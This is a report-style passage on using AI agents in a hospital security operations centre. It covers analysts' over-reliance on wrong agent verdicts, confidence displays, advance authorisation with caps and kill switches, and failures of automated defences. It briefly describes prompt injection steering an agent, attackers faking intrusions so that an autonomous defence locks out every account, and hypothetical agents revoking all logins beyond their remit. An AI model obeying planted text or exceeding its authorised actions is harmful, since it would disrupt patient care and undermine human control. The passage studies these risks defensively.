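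Analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious, and they spent 53 per cent longer than the control group on malicious emails. Its verdicts that an email was harmless influenced them much more. Analysts raised fewer false alarms when these verdicts were correct, but those who saw a wrong one were more than two and a half times as likely to miss the attack (about 26 of 56, compared with about 9 of the 52 who did not see it). This comparison rests on only one such error per analyst, but a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

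### Closing an alert is a decision

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless. Analysts who see those verdicts mostly agree with them, so having people read the emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

Showing analysts the agent's verdict makes their review worse, but they still catch more than half of the attacks that the agent missed. Going by the trial, if the agent wrongly called 100 malicious emails harmless, analysts would catch 83 of them without seeing its verdict and 54 after seeing it, while automatic closure would catch none.

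There is still a good practical case for Bono's proposal. Fuchs reports that many organisations already leave a large share of their alerts unread, which in effect closes those alerts without even an AI system having looked at them. If an analyst uses the time saved by automatic closure to read alerts that would otherwise go unread, the hospital may catch more attacks overall.

But closing an alert is still a decision, so someone must be responsible for it, as with isolating a server. Mistakes are also harder to notice. If software wrongly isolates the patient-records server, a ward will probably call within minutes, but nobody may notice a wrongly closed alert until the attacker does some damage. At the hospital, the chief operating officer should decide which kinds of alert software may close, and the provider's shift lead should be responsible for checking closed alerts for mistakes.

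The shift lead can do this by having an analyst review a random sample of closed alerts. If a share *m* of closed alerts are real attacks and the analyst recognises a share *s* of the attacks they see, the chance that they notice none in a sample of *n* is

(1 − *m* × *s*)ⁿ

Suppose that 1 per cent of closed alerts are real attacks. An analyst who recognises 83 per cent of real attacks, as Bono's control group did, must review about 360 closed alerts to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one. An analyst who sees the agent's verdict and recognises only 54 per cent must review about 550. The hospital should therefore hide the verdict from whoever checks the sample. When the analyst finds a mistake, the SOC should reopen other alerts that the agent closed for the same reason, since the agent probably repeated the mistake.

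A single wrong closure on the patient-records server could be disastrous, and sampling might miss it, so an analyst still closes those alerts individually. The hospital can also specify what the agent must find before closing any alert. Tsegai and colleagues saw agents run about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, even though dismissal ends the investigation. For mass file changes, the rule might require an approved change record that names the program, and a search that finds nothing would never be enough.

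### A more favourable study

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports another experiment, with an investigation agent from the company Dropzone AI. The Alliance, an industry association, says in its press release (2025) that it randomly assigned 148 people with security experience to work with or without the agent. Dropzone AI belongs to the Alliance and supported the project, but the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

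Each participant investigated two alerts, one about access to file storage on Amazon's cloud service and one about failed logins to Microsoft accounts. Those with the agent finished 45 per cent faster on the first and 61 per cent faster on the second. Those without it still had standard security tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

People with the agent were also more accurate, but it is unclear by how much. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports accuracy of 97 per cent with the agent and 68 per cent without it on the first alert, and 85 and 63 per cent on the second, gains of 29 and 22 percentage points. The press release gives the 22-point gain for the first alert and the 29-point gain for the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports 86 and 81 per cent for the group without the agent, which would reduce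 the gains to 11 and 4 points.

The Alliance also concludes that AI protects analysts from fatigue, but the two alerts it tested seem too few to show much about this. The Alliance scored each investigation on seven expected steps. Between the first alert and the second, the score fell by 29 per cent without the agent and 16 per cent with it. If everyone did the alerts in the same order, the second may have been harder to investigate without the agent.

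These results don't contradict Bono's, because the two studies tested different situations. Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC* explains that both alerts had already passed initial triage, so participants were examining activity that had already seemed suspicious. The published accounts do not mention any planted errors by the agent. In Bono's trial, too, analysts did fairly well when the agent flagged something as suspicious, but they had trouble when its output was wrongly reassuring. Dropzone AI says its product also "completely" automates initial triage, but the study did not test that stage, where a mistake would be hardest to notice.

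The group without the agent was wrong more often than the group with it, yet both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. The Alliance takes the similar ratings as a sign that the agent did not make people overconfident. The result is more worrying than the Alliance suggests, because a SOC lead who asks an analyst "How sure are you?" may learn little about whether the analyst is right.

### How a language model plans a response

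After establishing what probably happened, the system has to suggest what to do. A language model can produce a convincing plan for almost any incident, but some of the steps may achieve nothing. Two papers by the same three researchers propose ways to filter out such steps.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, describe recovery as six tasks: contain the attack, assess its extent, preserve evidence, remove the attacker, strengthen the system and restore services. Each task is either done or not done. The method then works as follows:

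1. The model reads the logs, a description of the network and current information about threats, and generates three candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, it predicts which of the six tasks would then be done.
3. It simulates the rest of the recovery from that point, action by action, until it predicts that all six are done.
4. It selects the candidate with the shortest simulated recovery and repeats the process for the next action.

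A useless action, such as patching a flaw that the system does not have, tends not to be chosen because it uses up a step without completing any task. Hammar and colleagues call such an action hallucinated, even if it is technically possible. In one of their test incidents, ransomware has infected an old Windows server. The reference answer has six actions: disconnect the server, look for other infected machines, copy the server's disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade the operating system on all the servers, and restore the data from a backup.

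Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, add a way for the system to decline to choose. The model predicts how long recovery would take after each of the three candidates. If *V* is the variance of these predictions, the system calculates

consistency = exp(−0.9 × *V*)

and goes ahead only if the result is above 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 further actions give a consistency of 1, so the system selects a candidate. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 give about 0.82, so it declines, gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, and tries again. The feedback could come from an expert or from a digital twin, a working copy of the network on which the system can safely try an action.

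The researchers set the threshold using 100 past cases in which they knew the selected action was useless. They prove that the system will then let a useless action through at most 5 per cent of the time, provided that new cases resemble the old ones, but a new kind of attack might not resemble them.

Both papers compare a fairly small model, trained on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses, with much larger general-purpose models on 25 incidents from four public datasets. The best of the larger models needed 16.21 actions on average to recover, compared with 13.46 for the 2025 method and 12.02 for the 2026 method. These are reductions of 17 and 26 per cent, somewhat less than the "up to" 22 and 30 per cent in the papers' summaries. Planning accounted for much of the improvement, since the 2025 method needed almost 21 actions without it. In the 2026 paper, the option to decline cut the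 share of useless actions from 6 to 2 per cent.

Both papers measure "recovery time" in actions rather than minutes, so disconnecting a cable counts the same as rebuilding a server. The researchers wrote the reference answers themselves, and no security team used the method during an incident. About 3 per cent of the 2025 method's plans failed to recover the system, and Hammar and colleagues advise that "in most cases" a person should check the actions before anyone carries them out. The larger models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

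The bigger problem for the hospital is that the method is designed to find the shortest recovery, so it doesn't favor actions that keep the wards running. Hammar and colleagues note that the 2026 method could take such constraints into account, but the hospital would have to supply them. Waiting ten minutes for IT to confirm a backup completes none of the six tasks, so the planner would probably reject it, although it may be the best choice for the patients.

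Agreement between predictions is also limited evidence that they are correct, because they may share a wrong assumption. If the logs contain nothing about a backup program, all three candidates may be based on the assumption of ransomware and lead to the same predicted recovery. The hospital can use a planner like this to generate options and drop the pointless ones, but the hospital itself should add waiting to the list.

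### What explanations and confidence scores do

The manager also has to judge how far to trust the system's findings, and the way the system presents them affects that judgment. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts with four kinds of AI explanation. Each participant saw four alerts with each kind.

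| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| A confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. When shown only a confidence bar, 42 per cent of participants said they rarely looked at the details. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but inexperienced participants tended to trust them too much. Bono's trial is consistent with this, since each false verdict in it came with a plausible reason.

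The study is small, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the advice preliminary. Participants always had an explanation, so the results can't show that any of these is better than none. Still, explanations that stated what would change the verdict took participants only a few more seconds per alert. A manager with ten minutes has time for that, even if such an explanation takes more effort to read.

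A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 60 per cent of the alerts scored at 60 per cent turn out to be attacks. The manager also has to know how to act on the score. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes displaying it with a threshold based on the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm. The formula is the same as the hospital's *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 9 per cent chance of being real.

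Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public dataset of network traffic with two conventional detection models. For one model, a rule that escalated alerts only above an uncalibrated score of 70 per cent missed 32,490 attacks. The proposed display and threshold missed 2,286, but raised false alarms from 9,285 to 20,396. No people took part in the test, which used a fixed rule for escalating alerts to represent each type of display, so the result mainly shows that a lower threshold catches more attacks. It is still unknown whether analysts would follow the threshold. The design also includes a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, defined as those between 45 and 55 per cent, but a threshold of 9 per cent would already have escalated all of these.

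The threshold is still worth displaying, because a manager who sees only "40 per cent likely to be ransomware" may conclude that it probably isn't and leave the server connected.

### The decision brief

The decision brief is the short account that the decision owner reads before choosing. It should fit on one screen. The hospital's brief needs these fields:

- Known facts, each with the record it came from and, where it matters, the time of that record. The analyst can then check the most important ones while the manager reads.
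- Missing evidence, including logs that the system could not reach and questions that nobody has answered.
- Rival explanations, with a rough probability for each and the best evidence for the less likely one. If the system can find only one explanation, the brief should say so.
- Options, always including waiting, with a time for the next check.
- Effects on services, for each option. Clinical staff should supply the list of wards that depend on each machine, because an AI system that guesses from network traffic may miss a ward that uses the records only in emergencies.
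- How to undo each option, how long that takes, and what harm would remain.
- The deadline, with what will happen if nobody answers.

The brief should end with the system's recommendation and what would change it, so that the manager reads the evidence first. The SOC should save the brief exactly as the manager saw it.

At 02:15, ten minutes after the first file changes, the hospital's brief might read:

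| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Isolate the patient-records server? |
| Known | An unfamiliar program has changed 4,100 files on the server since 02:05 (file log). Two of ten sampled files will not open (test at 02:13). The same program ran on an accounts workstation, now isolated (security software). |
| Missing | Server logins after 01:30. IT has not replied about a backup. |
| Explanations | Ransomware, about 60%. Unannounced backup, about 40%: the program has a backup company's name, but anyone can copy a name. |
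| Options | A: isolate now. B: keep the records read-only and check again at 02:25. |
| Effects | A: wards lose the records; intensive care has six patients. B: doctors can read but not update them; an attacker could still copy them. |
| Undo | A: reconnect in five minutes, but missed drug checks stay missed. B: immediate. |
| Deadline | 02:30. Without an answer, the SOC isolates the server. |
| Recommendation | A, unless IT confirms a backup. |

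The manager can use this to test the recommendation and decide what to check next. A 60 per cent chance of ransomware is far above the usual threshold of 10 per cent. If the six patients in intensive care raised the cost of a wrong isolation from $200,000 to $1 million and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to about 36 per cent, so isolating the server would still be the better choice. But the higher cost is a good reason to spend the next few minutes trying to reach whoever might have installed a backup program, because their answer could prevent a $1 million mistake.

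The manager should treat the 60 per cent as a rough estimate and ask what evidence it is based on, because the hospital will see too few attacks on this server to find out whether the system's probabilities are calibrated. The estimate depends heavily on the two files that will not open. If the analyst finds that the program has only locked them while copying, ransomware becomes considerably less likely and option B begins to look better.

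## Authorise urgent actions in advance, within limits

The brief gives the duty IT manager fifteen minutes to decide about the server. But CrowdStrike reported an attacker moving beyond the first machine in 27 seconds. To stop an attack that fast at the first machine, software has to act before anyone answers a phone.

A person can still own an urgent decision by making it beforehand. In an advance authorisation, a decision owner gives standing permission for a defined class of actions within stated limits, and software then acts without asking. The owner answers for the results just as they would for a decision made during the incident. That is only fair if they could see what they were agreeing to, so the permission has to state which actions may run, on which machines, at what times, on what evidence and for how long. Permission to "contain threats" is too vague because it leaves unclear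 whether the software may isolate the patient-records server. The owner could instead permit the software to isolate one office workstation for an hour if there are two separate signs of ransomware on it. They can then picture an accountant losing an hour's work to a false alarm and decide whether that is acceptable.

Unlike a playbook, an AI agent chooses among actions during the incident, so the limits have to hold whatever it chooses.

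### The SecODD framework

Kang and colleagues offer a detailed way to write such permissions in SecODD, the framework based on self-driving cars that they published in October 2026. They describe what an agent may do alone in four parts: the assets it may act on, the times, the sensitivity of the data involved and the responses it may use. If *A*, *T*, *D* and *P* are the sets of possible values for each part, the authorised domain is a subset of

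*A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

which is the set of all combinations. A hospital that distinguished four kinds of machine, three periods, three levels of sensitivity and five responses would have 180 combinations, and might authorise a dozen of them. The agent may not use a combination that nobody considered. The table simplifies the sample domain that Kang and colleagues give for a company's SOC.

| Part | What the agent may do alone | What it may not |
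|---|---|---|
| Assets | Act on non-production machines and sandboxed accounts | Act on customer-facing services or administrative roles in live systems |
| Times | Act during normal supervised operation and approved quiet periods | Act during maintenance, migrations, software releases and change freezes |
| Data | Act where data is public, internal or of low sensitivity | Touch sensitive personal data or trade secrets without explicit prior permission |
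| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate a single machine | Revoke every login in the organisation, or change policy for several customers at once |

A hospital could not copy this table unchanged. Most hospital workstations can open patient data, so the third row would stop the agent from acting on nearly all of them unless someone gave explicit permission.

Kang and colleagues add four control states, which set how much authority the agent has. In the advisory state, it proposes an action and a person approves it. In the reversible state, it acts alone where someone can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes more serious actions that people authorised in advance and must review afterwards. In the halt state, it stops work and keeps only minimal authority. An alarm, an override or a failed check on a software update can change the agent's state.

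The high-impact state is the hardest to interpret. In Kang and colleagues' example, the agent would use advance authority to freeze the account that a critical program runs under. Elsewhere, they require two people to approve any high-impact action that affects accounts, which would include this one. An organisation adopting the framework would have to decide which rule applies. Under the stricter rule, the agent could do very little alone in this state.

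For high-impact actions, the organisation must also meet seven conditions:

- It has declared the authorised domain, with a version number and a list of forbidden actions.
- People have authorised the actions beforehand and can review them within a set time.
- Independent testers have attacked the system, and have run it in shadow mode, where it records what it would do without doing it.
- Logs record the evidence, the software versions, the commands and any overrides, and nobody can alter them unnoticed.
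- Staff apply safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
- There are several ways to override the agent, and staff rehearse these and the undo steps on a published schedule.
- The organisation reports incidents to the responsible authority within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call this a safe harbor, but they do not propose legal immunity. Investigators can use the conditions to judge whether the organisation took due care. Reversible actions need to meet fewer conditions.

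In one of their two failure scenarios, an agent mistakes the approved file migration described earlier for ransomware. To prevent this, they would require two independent signs of ransomware before the agent contains anything, and would withdraw its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical machine.

The other scenario concerns login codes that change every few seconds and work only if the clocks on both sides agree. After maintenance, a clock drifts and many correct codes fail. An agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes every login in the organisation before anyone is told. Kang and colleagues' main remedy is to remove that power from the agent and require two people, one from the SOC and one responsible for accounts, to approve any such step. If there are signs of clock trouble, the agent could still limit the rate of login attempts,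 ask users for extra proof of identity, or block particular sources.

Kang and colleagues tested their rules by applying them to two scenarios they had written themselves, and took no measurements in a working SOC. It is unknown whether staff could keep the four-part list up to date, or how many real attacks would succeed while the agent waited in its advisory state.

### How existing systems divide their actions

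The *SENTINEL-RL* prototype sorts actions into three tiers. The lowest covers reading logs and querying other tools, which need no approval. The next covers reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox. In the third, an analyst must approve the action, and this tier includes disconnecting a computer, which makes the prototype stricter than Zeltser's test. Another part of the paper requires an analyst's approval for any change to the infrastructure, so it is unclear whether the reversible steps run without it.

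The researchers tested the prototype's detection on eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include known test attacks. The prototype found 87 per cent of the attack events, and 91 per cent of the events it flagged as malicious were attacks. If every flagged event triggered containment, about one action in eleven would hit harmless activity. The median time from the first warning sign to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.3 seconds. The paper's summary describes this as including human approval, but the breakdown includes no time for a person to approve anything. More than half of the 6.3 seconds goes on writing an explanation for the analyst, and choosing an action takes well under a second.

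Huynh and colleagues' system, described earlier, routes alerts by risk. Low-risk alerts go on a watchlist, and repeated activity can escalate them. Firewall blocks expire after a set time. If the system crashes while applying a block, it checks the firewall when it restarts. If it cannot confirm what happened, it holds the case for a person, because retrying could apply the block twice. All 96 functional tests and measurements in the laboratory gave the expected results.

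Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the language model improved the analysis. Fixed rules and prewritten notes met every automated criterion in all 30 runs. When a small language model was added, only 18 of 30 runs met every criterion, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer on average. A larger model might have done better, and Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed notes cover unfamiliar alerts poorly. But when a decision owner has already specified the action and the evidence for it, the hospital may not need a language model to carry it out.

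Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is the only one of these systems in wide commercial use. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first serious alert. Defender spent 102 of those seconds connecting the alerts and choosing a response. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user had opened the malicious file more than 80 seconds before that first alert. The attack did not spread, and Microsoft argues that waiting for a person might have let it succeed. That is plausible, but a single case chosen by the seller cannot show how often waiting would have that result.

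Microsoft says it first runs new detection rules for the product in an audit mode, then releases them to customers gradually once they meet its quality requirements. Security staff can undo every automatic action. The hospital could ask any vendor for similar evidence, ideally gathered on the hospital's own network.

### When automated defences cause the disruption

In April 2025, staff at many organisations were locked out of their Microsoft accounts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* quotes Microsoft's explanation. Microsoft had been storing some users' login tokens, the data that keeps a person signed in, when it should have stored only information about the tokens. When it cancelled them as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been stolen. The lockouts even affected people who log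 in without a password.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes one user's lockout that Saturday morning. The audit log showed that a component the writer had never come across forced a new login at 05:01. Microsoft's systems had added the component to the organisation's account about a minute earlier. (Microsoft dates the false alerts to the Sunday, so its explanation may not cover every lockout.) Even if the hospital writes a careful authorisation for its own agent, a supplier could cause this kind of disruption by adding automation that nobody at the hospital has approved. The contract should therefore require notice of any new automatic action.

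False detections can also destroy harmless files. Microsoft's *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) describes how a Defender rule against malicious Office macros began to match harmless files on 13 January 2023. Defender deleted the files, most of which were shortcuts people use to open programs. A corrected update stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts. Microsoft published separate recovery tools for many of the affected programs, but not all, and was still improving the tools ten days later.

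A defence can also respond badly to a real attack. On 30 July 2024, attackers flooded Microsoft's Azure cloud service with traffic, and automatic protection switched on. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by The Stack that an error in the defences "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it". Some customers had trouble connecting for up to eight hours. *DDoS cyberattack affects several Microsoft services*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists services from web hosting to parts of Microsoft 365 among those affected. The attack was correctly detected, so a more accurate detector would not have helped.

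CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024, which often comes up in arguments about automated defence, was caused by a software fault rather than a mistaken response to an attack. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that a routine configuration update crashed the Windows computers that received it. SC Media UK reports that the update's format defined 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, so the software read memory it should not have. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of affected systems at more than eight million. An analyst reviewing containment decisions could not have prevented the crash.

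Faulty updates need a different remedy, such as testing each update on a few machines before installing it everywhere. This may conflict with Kang and colleagues' condition that staff install safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline, so the hospital should agree a deadline that leaves time for testing. The two problems can overlap, since the false detections of January 2023 also began with an update. Limits on automatic deletion would have reduced the damage in 2023 but would not have helped the computers that crashed in 2024.

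Even successful containment can cause confusion. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise their own software had imposed the restrictions, mistook them for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. Each automatic action should therefore trigger a notice to the people on duty, stating why it was taken and when it will end.

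### Attacks that exploit the response

An attacker who knows that software will disable accounts that appear to be under attack can trigger it deliberately to cause disruption. Enriquez (2026) tested this in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a SANS Institute paper, on a small network with 18 user accounts. According to CSO Online, Enriquez imitated an intruder's behaviour across many accounts until Microsoft's product identified an attack with high confidence. The product then disabled all 18 accounts, including the main administrator's, so nobody could manage the network.

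High precision offers little protection here, because the detector correctly reports hostile behaviour and the harm comes from the size of the response. SANS's dean of research told CSO Online that the danger arises mainly when organisations leave such features unconfigured. Microsoft, which declined to comment on the paper, recommends leaving automatic disruption on and excluding selected users or devices where necessary.

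Exempting accounts also creates a risk, since an attacker who learns which ones are exempt will try to use them. The hospital should exempt very few, such as an emergency administrator account that nobody uses for daily work, and should send any unusual activity on them straight to a person.

In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel warns that prompt injection may also push an agent towards a particular action. Planted text could equally cause it to ignore an attack. Better models may be harder to fool, but the hospital should not depend on that. If the security product itself blocks the isolation of a sixth workstation, the agent cannot exceed that limit even if planted text leads it to try.

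### The limits that make an authorisation safe

Automatic expiry prevents an emergency measure from becoming permanent because nobody remembers to remove it. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes blocking rules that the software-hosting company added during past attacks and left in place. The rules wrongly blocked three or four of every 100,000 requests until users complained. GitHub now treats such measures as temporary unless someone decides to make them permanent and records the decision.

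The hospital cannot assume that its tools do this. Microsoft's automatic isolation ends by itself, but a machine isolated with the ordinary command in the same product stays isolated until someone releases it, according to the security provider Attic Security. Other tools let administrators set a duration, such as the one described in Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*.

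Letting an isolation expire can reconnect a machine the attacker still controls. At the earlier figures of $100 a minute for a real attack on a workstation and $500 for a wrong isolation, an infected machine that reconnects unnoticed costs more than a wrong isolation after five minutes. The software should therefore remind someone before the isolation expires, so that a person decides whether to extend it.

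A cap on the number of machines or accounts matters because automated mistakes tend to occur together. A faulty detection rule can cause five wrong isolations in a few seconds. If one isolation in a hundred were wrong and the mistakes were unrelated, the chance of five wrong isolations in a row would be one in ten billion.

Suppose the hospital has 400 office workstations. A false detection on all of them would cost $200,000 without a cap and $2,500 with a cap of five. But if a real attack reached 20 workstations at once, the cap would leave 15 of them waiting for a person, and a 20-minute wait would cost $30,000. On these figures, the cap is worthwhile unless such attacks are more than about six times as common as mass false detections. The cost of waiting falls if the person who can lift the cap is already on duty.

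The cap also needs a reset rule. In one case Microsoft describes, Defender contained an account that attackers were using to encrypt files, and later the same day they tried again with other accounts. A persistent attack would use up a cap that never reset, but if the cap reset every hour, someone could feign an attack to get five more workstations disabled each time. It is better for a person to reset the cap after looking at what happened.

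The permission also needs a list of protected systems, like the one in Huynh and colleagues' prototype. Enriquez's test suggests the list should cover the accounts and computers that staff would need to reverse a mistake.

Staff should also practise reversing the agent's actions. Kang and colleagues would suspend an agent's authority if a rehearsal failed or took longer than the time allowed. In *SENTINEL-RL*, the agent writes a script to reverse each action it proposes and attaches it to the incident record, but nobody will have rehearsed a script written during an incident. The design also tests each action on a simulated copy of the network, which might reveal that a server is the only one of its kind. *SENTINEL-RL* reports no results from these tests.

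The second check has to use different evidence from the first, because two tools that read the same log share its errors. In Kang and colleagues' clock scenario, a single harmless cause produces a thousand failed logins, which may look like a thousand signs of an attack.

Finally, people need to be able to stop the agent without relying on it. Kang and colleagues require at least two separate ways to do this, and *SENTINEL-RL* has a switch that returns the system to simple rule-based logging in under a minute. The timers that end each isolation should also run outside the agent. Otherwise, stopping the agent could leave machines cut off with nothing to reconnect them.

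### The hospital's authorisation

The hospital can put these limits into a one-page permission, which the chief operating officer signs.

| Field | Authorisation |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate a workstation, keeping its connection to the security software |
| Machines | Listed office workstations, up to five until the provider's shift lead resets the count |
| Never | The patient-records server or any other server, ward and operating-theatre computers, medical devices, IT administrators' computers |
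| Times | Any hour, except during planned changes to those workstations. If the agent cannot read the change calendar, it may only recommend |
| Evidence | One program changing files in bulk, and a separate sign of attack such as files that no longer open. A fixed script must also find that the program is not approved backup software |
| Duration | 60 minutes each. The shift lead gets a call at once and a reminder after 45 minutes, and may extend the isolation |
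| Undo | Reconnect through the security software. The SOC rehearses this monthly, and the permission lapses if it takes more than five minutes |
| Stop | The shift lead or the duty IT manager, by withdrawing the agent's login or by phoning the network engineer |
| Expiry | 90 days after signature, unless the chief operating officer renews it |

On the Saturday night, the software isolates the accounts workstation at 02:11 and calls the shift lead. If the cause is the new backup program, the hospital has lost very little, because nobody in accounts is working at that hour. If the same program appears on seven more workstations, the software isolates four of them, which reaches the cap, and leaves the other three to the shift lead. Reaching the cap means that an attack is spreading quickly or the detection is badly wrong, and a person should look at the case either way.

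The software may not isolate the patient-records server under this permission, however strong the evidence. It may make the records read-only for a short time, under a separate permission from the chief operating officer. The rule to take the server offline at 02:30 if nobody answers is for the provider's staff, who can still notice a change and call again.

Before signing, the chief operating officer needs to know how many mistakes to expect. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept that one or two per cent of automatic actions will be false alarms that someone has to reverse by hand. If the software isolated 50 workstations a year, that would mean at most one mistake a year, which seems acceptable, but the same rate might not be acceptable for computers on a ward.

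### The case for wider autonomy

Some people in the industry consider limits like these too cautious. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and fix threats at machine speed. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* warns that an attacking agent can overwhelm human control points through speed alone. Robert Enderle, a technology consultant, told CSO Online that modern attacks make human response times effectively obsolete. Aubley runs Sevii, which sells AI defence, and Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft also sell automated security products.

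The argument does not depend on vendors, though. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, an older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the agents of its time as rudimentary but expected effective ones to be "a substantial boon to society". In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, the incident responder Matt Bromiley recalls an intruder who went from exploring a network to moving between its machines within minutes, a stage that usually gives defenders time to catch up.

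But the need for speed justifies only acting without asking at the time, which advance authorisation already allows. Once the chief operating officer has signed, the hospital's software can isolate a workstation as quickly as a fully autonomous system could. In Microsoft's QNET case, the isolation applied only to workstations, ended by itself and could be reversed by staff, so the case supports bounded automation at least as well as it supports full autonomy. Similarly, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, proposes that a commander authorise AI-generated software patches in advance, to go live at once when a specified mission comes under threat.

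There are also reasons to distrust an agent without such limits. According to an article in SecurityWeek, a fully autonomous system feeds its own output into its next decision, so an error in the original data can affect everything that follows. In a 2026 SANS survey of 536 practitioners, reported by Help Net Security, 63 per cent saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said it had done so more than twenty times. These are self-reports about many kinds of tool, so they do not give an error rate for containment.

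The hospital's permission can cover attacks that nobody has seen before, because it lists defensive actions rather than attacks. Isolating a workstation works against new malware, provided that the malware leaves the signs the permission requires. The permission fails if a new attack leaves different signs, or if stopping it takes an action that is not on the list. Supporters of wider autonomy can therefore object, with some force, that nobody can list responses to an attack they have not imagined. Palo Alto Networks argues that an attacking agent can connect facts from across an organisation and find weaknesses its defenders would not anticipate.

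Kang and colleagues' exception for severe ransomware partly answers the objection because it lets an agent go beyond its usual limits when specified conditions hold, but someone still has to think of those conditions. Bromiley also says that practitioners find AI good at structured problems and weak at novel ones that depend on context. If so, full autonomy would rely most on the agent's judgement where that judgement is worst. Newer models may narrow this gap, and the hospital can widen the permission as agents do better in its own tests.

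Until then, the hospital could lose its records because of the limits. A fast and unfamiliar attack might encrypt the server before anyone answers the phone, when an autonomous agent might have prevented it. At $200,000 for a wrong isolation and $1.8 million for an unchecked attack, letting the agent isolate the server would break even if it stopped one such attack for every nine wrong isolations. That standard may be achievable, and a hospital with few intensive-care patients and slow on-call staff might reasonably accept it. But an attacker can cause more wrong isolations at will by feigning attacks, and could choose a night when intensive care is full and each wrong isolation does the equivalent of $1 million of harm. To break even then, the agent would have to stop more than one real attack for every two wrong isolations.

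## Keep approval meaningful under time pressure

Every limit on the hospital's software leaves some decisions to a person, and during a spreading attack those decisions arrive together. Suppose that by 03:00 on the Saturday the software has isolated the five workstations its permission allows, and the same program has appeared on twenty more. The agent asks the provider's shift lead to approve isolating all twenty, along with ten other actions such as disabling accounts and extending blocks on outside addresses. The shift lead now has thirty requests in an hour, and each takes about four minutes to check properly.

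### How speed wears oversight down

If *λ* is the number of requests an hour and *t* is the number of minutes each one needs, the number of reviewers must be at least

*λ* × *t* / 60

Thirty requests at four minutes each need 120 minutes of review, so the shift lead alone has half the time required. If the shift lead still gives each request four minutes, fifteen will be waiting by 04:00, and the next one will wait an hour. Even two reviewers would fall behind, because requests come in bursts. With three, the average wait would be just under two minutes, according to a standard queueing model.

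Most people in this position would speed up rather than let the queue grow. At two minutes a request, they will probably stop checking the original records, because the AI system's summary is quicker to read. They then start to rely on its framing instead of their own judgement. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One manager described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. With only two minutes, a reviewer will read about encrypted transfers and approve the block without asking what IT had scheduled for that night, which they might have done with four.

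Other requests get no review at all. If a timer lets an action run when nobody answers, silence counts as consent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces an older ten-level scale of automation, in which software that acts once a person approves is at level 5 and software that acts unless a person vetoes it in time is at level 6. If a reviewer is too overloaded to answer in time, the hospital can move from level 5 to level 6 without anyone having chosen to.

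Someone will then try to shorten the approval queue. Suppose that at 03:30 the chief operating officer raises the limit on automatic isolations from five workstations to fifty "until the attack is over", and nobody formally declares it over. The following Tuesday, a false detection isolates fifty workstations. At the earlier figure of $500 each, this costs $25,000, compared with $2,500 under the old limit.

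The loss of skill takes months. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators who only monitor a machine lose the abilities they need to take over from it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents likewise wears down the critical thinking it requires. An analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study compared the loss of skill to forgetting how to read a paper map.

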